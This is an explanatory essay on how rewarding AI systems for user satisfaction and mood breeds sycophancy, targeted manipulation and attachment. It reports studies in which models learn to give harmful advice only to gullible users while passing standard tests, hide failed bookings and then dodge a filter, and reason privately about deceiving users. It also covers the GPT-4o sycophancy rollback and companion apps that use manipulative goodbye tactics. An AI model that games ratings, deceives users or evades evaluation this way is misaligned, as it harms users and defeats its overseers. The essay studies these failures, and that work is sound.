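In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning they could give good ratings to harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, since many people would rather hear a hard truth, so they mixed gameable users with others who rated encouragement poorly. The model could read notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

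Even when only 2 per cent of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It gave opposite advice to two users whose notes differed only in the character traits they described.

Such a small group can matter if the model can identify its members. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. It then raises the expected rating whenever the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds that any given user is gameable are 1 to 49, so the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that appears only in gameable users' files meets this condition.

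A model can learn to target gameable users from clues that have nothing to do with gullibility. With equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced the notes on character with hints about a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than before. When the researchers removed the notes and made the opening messages identical, so that the model had only the conversation to go on, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with others. A personal assistant with access to its user's email would have much better clues.

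Standard tests are likely to miss targeted behaviour. On tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original, probably because nothing in the tests resembled the users it had learned to target.

### What safety training and filtering repaired

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

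They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in a fourth version used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about whether the user should travel, which also avoided a bad rating. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Users who then decide to stay at home may never learn that their booking failed, as they would have if they had turned up without a ticket.

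The filter worked better in the therapy and politics settings, where the conversations it let through were much less harmful. But the model still learned harmful behavior from these borderline conversations. A filter can therefore work well on individual conversations without preventing the model from becoming more harmful overall.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained in the therapy setting to think in a private scratchpad before replying. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving them for their own benefit. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning* but do not treat it as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

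### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so, or whether they would take the advice. In the setting where users had doubts about a harmful action, the action turned out well for anyone who tried it, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this was unrealistic. The simulated conversations also ended after one or two exchanges, whereas real users can compare experiences with friends or return angry a week later.

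The experiment shows that safety training may not withstand a badly chosen reward, and that a small group of users can supply enough of that reward. The result depends less on realistic simulation than it might seem to, because it needs only a few people who rate responses as the simulated users did. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions, where the stakes were lower.

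Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are now old, and a more capable model might follow its safety training better or get better at exploiting ratings. The effect of longer conversations is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten exchanges and found no large increase in harm, but training was so unstable that they blamed the method.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 newer models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. In one example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top answer on Reddit said that visitors were supposed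 to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intentions and faulted the park.

GPT-5 was the newest model in the group, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, dates the tests to between March and August 2025. Outside the Reddit posts, most replies neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, and the endorsement rates leave these replies out. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The tests can't show how much of the sycophancy came from training on ratings and how much the models had picked up from human writing.

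### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, became a large unplanned test. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea and sometimes supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the episode, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, to which the chatbot responded with some that praised hunger. OpenAI said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

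The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The savings plan example shows how this can happen. Flattery earns more reward than correction once satisfaction has more than half the weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0.35 and each of three changes adds 0.06. One change raises the weight to 0.41, and correction still earns more, 6.77 to 6.05. All three raise it to 0.53, and flattery earns more, 6.65 to 6.41. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

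The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model. Such trials track ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win thumbs up was therefore very unlikely to fail it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

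The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the figures looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

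These changes address the failure to notice the problem. The first statement also included a promise to change the reward itself by giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when the faults in advice appear within weeks. But rewarding long-term satisfaction can also favour flattery, as it did in the savings plan example, where contented users were more likely to return.

OpenAI's account is the main evidence about the cause, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone would have produced the same model. It is better evidence of a problem with testing, because a well-resourced company asked users whether they liked the model and treated their approval as a reason to release it.

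### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also studied how sycophantic advice affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. According to the preprint, some chatbots were instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and others to treat them as the opposite.

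Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Those who received support rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the live conversations. They were less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read supportive replies, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

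Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive replies. In the live conversations they rated the quality of these replies 9 per cent higher, trusted the chatbot's ability 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

Labelling advice as AI-generated may not protect people from being swayed by it. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but supportive replies influenced both groups about equally. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. Supportive replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

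Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The differences could come from support making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. This matters most in the live conversations, where no one had judged who was at fault, so the chatbot may have criticised some people who had done nothing wrong. The first two experiments are better evidence that sycophancy distorts judgement, but their participants only imagined the conflict. All three experiments measured intentions after a single session, and nobody checked whether people later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

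The preference for flattery looks fairly small, given that the alternative in the live conversations was a chatbot told to find the user's behaviour immoral. Tactful criticism might have lost even less approval. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy without lowering ratings much, although training that rewards small differences over millions of conversations would still favour sycophancy.

### How users rated risky conversations

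Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for related problems in ordinary use. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 without showing researchers the text. They measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

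Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

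The assistant usually distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already suspected, for instance that colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and seldom by making things up. These users asked for confirmation and built on it. In other conversations, people asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. Some came back and said that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

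The researchers separately examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had chosen to give feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of risk. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes preferred the riskier reply, so adding honesty to the training goals did not reliably remove the problem.

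The ratings could mean that people approve of replies they will later regret, or that they want to hand over some decisions. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings could reflect a "robust human desire to defer". Someone who lets an assistant write a difficult message may have no time or talent for it and be quite happy with the result. Some people did regret their messages, but the study couldn't count those who never returned to say so. Most of the people who had acted on false beliefs still held them, and some thanked the assistant, so even a much later rating from them would probably have been positive.

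Claude itself made the classifications. In more than 95 per cent of test cases they fell within one level of a human judgement, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. People who choose to give feedback may also differ from other users. The study is still valuable because it covers real users and a recent model, and its pattern of approval matches the one in Cheng's experiments.

### When satisfaction is good evidence

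One reason to keep using satisfaction is that a company that ignores what its users like must decide for itself what is good for them, which gives it more power. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces its user's values with its own can disempower them, however good its intentions. Ratings also reveal faults that no tester thought to look for. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Users' complaints also helped expose the problems with the April update, even though users in the earlier trial had liked it.

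This defence holds best when people can check the result before they rate it. A programmer who runs the code first has good evidence of whether the answer worked, but may miss a hidden fault. The defence also holds for matters of taste, such as whether a story was too long. In both cases the assistant has to improve the work to improve the rating. The defence is weaker when someone asks whether they were right to shout at their sister, because agreeing with them can raise the rating without improving the answer, and the sister doesn't get to rate it.

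The harm from misguided ratings also depends on how a company uses them. A few do little harm if staff read complaints to find faults. But if the company trains a model on the ratings, the model can learn from those few to treat certain people differently, as happened in the simulation with 2 per cent of users.

Asking users for their ratings later would often give better evidence, although an agent that had changed what a user wanted could still get a good rating. It also helps to ask about the result instead of the agent. For the savings plan, a company could ask six months later whether the money was there when the user needed it.

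## Managing mood and attachment

A thumbs up records what a user thought of a reply. Some developers now skip such ratings and reward an agent for changing how the user feels. They have published their reward formulas, so anyone can calculate how much reward an agent gets for soothing a user.

### Rewarding an agent for a calmer user

The most detailed example is *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,222 role-play scenarios from Nanjing University and Alibaba. An agent talks to a simulated user for up to eight turns, and its score depends on how the user's state changes.

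The scenarios fall into four types. In Support, something has happened to the user and the agent tries to comfort them. In Defense, the user pushes for something the agent shouldn't agree to, and the agent has to refuse while keeping the conversation friendly. In Repair, the agent has made a mistake and tries to win back trust. In Charm, the agent speaks first and tries to build rapport with someone who hasn't asked for it.

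After each reply, the simulator model (Qwen3-Max) writes a short private reflection, updates two numbers and answers in character. *Negative emotion* runs from 0 (calm) to 100 (at breaking point). *Relation* runs from 0 (hostile) to 100 (open and trusting). The simulator's instructions label them anger and trust.

The agent's reward for each turn is half the fall in the negative emotion score plus half the rise in the relation score, divided by 100. If one reply lowers negative emotion from 80 to 60 and raises relation from 20 to 30, the reward is ½ × 20/100 + ½ × 10/100 = 0.15. Actual rewards are smaller because the instructions limit each change to 8 points in an ordinary turn and 10 in an extreme one.

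The agent also receives a reward based on the user's state at the end of the conversation. Each scenario specifies a starting state, a realistic success and a clear failure. For both negative emotion and relation, the agent scores 0 if the number ends where it started, 1 if it reaches the success level and −1 if it reaches the failure level. The reward is the average of the two scores. If success in the example meant a negative emotion of 40 and a relation of 60, a conversation that ended after that one reply would score 0.5 for negative emotion and 0.25 for relation, for a reward of 0.375.

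Training combines the two rewards. The agent plays each scenario eight times, and every turn in a conversation gets credit based on how that conversation's final score compares with the average of the eight. The researchers then add to each turn's credit 15 times the difference between that turn's reward and the average turn reward in the conversation. This shifts credit toward the turns that soothed the user most, without changing the conversation's total.

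The method works well by its own measure. Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means leaving users as they were and 100 means reaching the realistic success every time. The larger Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4 to 28.7. The best of the 15 models that Zhu and colleagues compared without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 23.0. Most of the small model's gain came from the per-turn reward, without which it reached only −4.9.

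| Scene | Example | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A user laid off after eight years can't face telling the family | −43.3 | +43.5 |
| Defense | A customer demands a refund after the deadline | −21.4 | +0.2 |
| Repair | The agent plays a partner who forgot an anniversary | −35.9 | +15.6 |
| Charm | The agent plays a student meeting a reserved new roommate | +14.6 | +37.8 |

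### What the reward leaves out

Neither reward includes a term for honesty. Developers often add a penalty for diverging from the original model, which might preserve some of its honesty, but Zhu and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0 for the smaller model and 0.0005 for the larger one. The shortened instructions printed in the paper have the simulator mark down stock phrases, lectures and repetition, and give credit for content that fits the user's situation, but they don't mention truthfulness.

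The simulator would have trouble detecting false statements in any case, because it receives a description of the user, while the agent receives a separate description of its own role, knowledge and permissions. In one published example, a customer asks for a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. The untrained model repeats the rule until the customer is furious. The trained model asks what went wrong, learns that a feature is missing, and offers to request a fix and give a credit for the wasted time. Zhu and colleagues regard this offer as within the policy, and if so it is much better service. But an invented credit would probably calm the simulated customer just as well.

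The design does have two features that discourage simple appeasement. First, it includes Defense scenes, which test whether an agent can handle a user who wants the wrong thing. All 15 models scored below zero on these, though nearly all did well at comforting people. Second, it sets realistic targets. An agent succeeds in a Defense scene if the user is less frustrated and still willing to talk. The final score stops rising at that point, so the agent gains nothing more by delighting the user.

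These features reduce the incentive to give in but don't remove it. The trained small model averages only 0.2 on Defense, so it could still raise its score a lot by calming users further, and the score depends on how the user feels rather than on whether the agent held its position.

The adjustment for each turn may even discourage refusals. In an invented example, a refusal makes both numbers worse by 4 points, and the next two replies improve both by 4 and then 6. The turns score −0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, which average 0.02. Suppose the conversation ended well enough for each turn to start with a credit of 0.5. The refusal is 0.06 below average, so its credit falls to 0.5 − 15 × 0.06 = −0.4, while the other turns rise to 0.8 and 1.1. Training would then make the refusal less likely, even though it was part of a better conversation than most. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often their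 trained models gave in or made false promises.

Forty-two annotators checked the simulator's rankings by playing the users in 4,416 comparisons between pairs of the 15 models. Their ranking largely matched Qwen3-Max's, with a correlation of 0.82. But the 15 models didn't include the ones that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the reward, so the comparisons can't show whether people would also prefer the trained versions.

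*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from Tencent, has a simpler reward and fewer safeguards. Its simulated user has a single emotion score from 0 to 100, and the agent's reward is the final score divided by 100. Training on 500 supportive conversations raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues instructed the agent to improve a friend's mood or "make your relationship with them closer". They call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out each score in reasoning steps that researchers can read. In mathematics, a verifiable reward means that a program can check the answer, but nobody can check these simulated feelings against a real person's.

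### Comfort as a goal

There are good reasons to train agents to comfort people. Someone who has just lost a job may be unable to use practical advice until they are calmer, and a customer who is shouting may not hear that a partial refund is available. Ignoring feelings can also do harm. In the Support scenes, the untrained Qwen3-8B left its simulated users feeling considerably worse than when they started.

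Some evidence from real people also supports comfort as a goal. In a seven-day experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who didn't use the chatbot, but on most days users were less lonely after their session than non-users were. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. It also describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than students without one.

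Agreement can also bring relief, and is often easier to provide than help. In one EIBench scenario, Lin has fallen out with Sam and wants their mutual friend Wei, played by the agent, to say that Sam was out of line and drop Sam from the group's weekend plan. Wei has heard only Lin's side. Wei also knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell anyone. The agent's instructions are to make Lin feel heard without taking sides. Taking Lin's side would probably soothe her sooner, although the simulator is instructed not to let her soften in the first three or four turns. The reward does not take Sam's feelings into account.

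An agent trained in this way also learns to meet one simulator's standard for feeling better. The simulators in EIBench favoured their own models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came tenth of the 15 models when Qwen3-Max played the user, and second when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user itself, and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Once Zhu and colleagues excluded these two models, the rankings agreed closely, so the bias doesn't make the test useless. But the trained 8B model's score fell from 22.4 with the simulator it had trained on to 16.6 with DeepSeek playing the user. It lost most in Support and Charm, where the scenes depend heavily on what counts as warmth. Human annotators also seemed to give more weight than the simulators to whether a model spoke as if it were on their side.

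Like a rating given on the spot, the score also comes too early to show whether the credit arrived, or whether the person who lost their job managed to tell their family. More realistic emotions in the simulator wouldn't fix this. Comfort seems a reasonable goal for an agent that has separate reasons to be honest and useful, but a poor choice as the only training goal.

Charm scenes go further than comfort, because the agent succeeds by making someone like it. This is also what companion apps sell.

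### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so longer use tends to increase their revenue. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

An app can easily intervene when a user says goodbye. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 12 and 23 per cent included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. The researchers therefore sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps, each after an exchange of four messages from each side. GPT-4o, rather than a real user, wrote the user's part of the exchange.

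Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used no manipulative tactics. Flourish focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation, and was the only one without paid extras at the time. This fits the idea that the business model matters, though a single app is a weak basis for comparison.

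De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 different people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

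| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average seconds stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Acts as if physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 48 |
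| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | – | – |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, but enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of them. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at something more. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, though not why they stayed longer, probably because some wrote a quick retort before leaving. Among 250 people who replied after one of the tactics, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie that "you have been more than enough".

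The most effective tactic, hinting at something more to say, also put people off least. It kept them in the conversation about six times as long as a neutral farewell did. They recognised it as more manipulative, but were no more likely to want to leave the app. A company that watched only usage and cancellations would therefore learn to stop begging users to stay but continue using the hint. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an existing bond.

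The hint is a good example of influence that is indifferent to reasons, since it works whether or not the companion has anything to say. But the audit can't show what caused these replies. Developers may have written them into the app's instructions, training may have favoured them, or the model may have been playing a clingy character. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users may want a possessive character to act possessively. Role-play explains less about Replika's replies, because Replika presents itself as a single caring companion.

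The experiments also measured only the next few minutes. Staying 82 seconds longer does little harm, and the people who said they would leave the app had only imagined using it. Researchers need to follow people for longer to find out what attachment does to them.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning compulsive use that causes harm.

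On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized slightly less with other people. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the results can't show whether it caused either change. The season or holidays could have had the same effect.

The differences between conditions were small. People in the engaging-voice group talked the longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for the text group. Yet after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the engaging-voice group was less dependent on the chatbot than the text group, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and less lonely, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale. Talking about personal topics made people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than choosing topics freely did.

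Adjusting for time spent talking could hide part of the harm. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, then comparing people who talked for equal lengths of time leaves out that effect.

Heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot, and had more problematic use. But nobody assigned them to heavier use, so they may have talked to the chatbot more because they were lonely. "Heavy" is also relative here, since even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

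The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), adds that the researchers recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than two in five finished. If people who disliked the chatbot or grew too attached to it were more likely to drop out, the results would underrepresent them. The tenth of participants who used the chatbot most had clear drops in contact with other people and clear increases in dependence. They were most often assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topics, probably the condition closest to a companion app.

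Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional signs, such as expressions of affection or requests for support, focusing on heavy users of the voice feature. Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never showed a given sign, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could therefore be low even if a small group were deeply attached. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users, a minority of whom considered ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, so the research could use data that outsiders can't get, but the company was also studying its own product.

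### Liking less and wanting more

The best test of whether a warmer agent is better for people is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers found a pattern in Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity, called a *steering vector*, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim feelings and talk about itself, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers could vary the strength continuously, like the dose in a drug trial, and they used five levels.

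In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. In both groups, nearly nine in ten people finished.

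At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they had come to like the distant ones more. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people value warmth in the long run.

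Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used these versions were also nearly 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, but they felt less and less understood by the model. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect on attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

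The trial also gave people the option of a final goodbye, which took extra time, and 44 per cent chose it. This is limited evidence of attachment, because Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the warm and distant versions, and some people presumably said goodbye out of politeness.

Despite this attachment, relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. Each was a combined score from standard questionnaires, with emotional health covering depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health covering loneliness and contact with others. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05, so any average effect over the month was probably tiny. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but this improvement shrank with repetition. Those who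 discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychology of addiction between *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while liking it less. In this trial, 23 per cent of participants showed that pattern. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. Among those who also discussed their feelings, about one more person showed it for every 11, compared with people who used a distant version and didn't discuss their feelings.

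These ratings are not diagnoses. Sadness at the end of a paid month of conversation is far from addiction, and many healthy attachments also bring sadness at parting. Because the participants came from the general population and talked on a schedule, the trial can't show how often lonely or distressed people would return by choice, or whether they would gain more from the conversations or be hurt more by them.

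### Evidence that people are better off

People's return to an agent does not prove that it helps them. The experiment with the frustrating web game relied on a similar inference when it used longer play as a sign of relief. The farewell experiments show why such inferences are unreliable. People who received the hint stayed far longer than those who received a neutral farewell, but in the follow-up experiment the two groups rated the prospect of carrying on as equally enjoyable.

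Time spent with an agent isn't proof of harm either. In the ChatGPT trial, people talked longest to the engaging voice, but they became no more dependent than others who talked for as long. Someone may return to an agent every evening because it teaches them Portuguese well, and may be sorry to lose it. To learn whether they are better off, a researcher has to measure something else, such as how much Portuguese they speak or how lonely they are, and compare it with what would have happened without the agent.

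How much a chatbot appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with distant ones, so their result doesn't show that chatbots in general don't help people. The seven-day study of loneliness included a group without a chatbot and found some benefit. The *Hyper Attachment* review also describes a study that compared texting a chatbot every day with texting a randomly chosen person. Texting a person reduced loneliness more, though the pairs had the advantage of having met briefly beforehand. A companion chatbot can therefore be better than nothing but still leave someone worse off if it replaces a friend.

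That possibility makes it important to measure users' contact with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, through it, lower wellbeing. This doesn't establish cause, since people whose friendships are already fading may turn to a companion. But an agent could produce the same result without any bad conversations if it made each evening a little more pleasant, so that calling a friend seemed less necessary.

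A long-term user's stated desire for an AI companion doesn't settle the matter, because the agent may have helped create that desire. In Kirk's trial, repeated use of a relationship-seeking model increased people's interest in having an AI companion at all, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

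## Changing what people want

Preferences are the hardest state of mind for an agent to manage well, because a user whose preferences it has helped to change will use the new ones to decide whether the change was good. We can no longer ask their earlier self, who might have objected. Trust and mood are easier to check. If a robot raises someone's trust, we can compare that trust with how often the robot drops things. If a companion app lifts someone's mood, we can check later whether their life has improved.

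*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow. The problem is worse if the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant would then soothe her, and she would end up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome that might horrify the Alice who originally asked for help.

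### A model of changing preferences

The usual model of an agent acting over many steps is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. The same reward function R(s, a, s′) scores every step.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, by adding a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). A transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that an action leads to a particular new world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

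The same step can now have several scores. Ordering a burger might score badly by the early Alice's reward function and well by the later Alice's. If no policy is best by the reward function of every cognitive state that the person could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. Even a complete description of the problem then doesn't determine what the agent should do, because someone still has to choose which version of the person's reward function to use for each step.

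An apparently simpler approach is to use a single reward function that treats θ as one more fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that, on its natural reading, this proposal lets each version of the person score the steps they live through. That is one possible answer to whose preferences count, and it still needs a defence.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the agent's policy with one of doing nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state will still change if the agent does nothing, and the *natural reward evolution* is the set of probabilities of the different courses that state could take. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person.

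This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. It also includes welcome influence, such as a tutor's. The definition compares the world with and without the system, so it depends on what counts as the system's absence. In a news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

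### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an agent can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to his normal self. Each version of Bob scores the agent's actions as follows.

| Who scores the step | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Bob | 10 | −100 |
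| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent maximises total reward, and Bob's preferences at the start of each step determine the reward for that step. Influencing him gives a reward of −100 on the first step, because normal Bob scores it, and 100 on each later step. Over H steps, influence gives a total of 100H − 200, while doing nothing gives 10H. Doing nothing gives the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but influence does over three steps (100 against 30) and ten steps (800 against 100). An agent that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although normal Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy material even if he becomes one.

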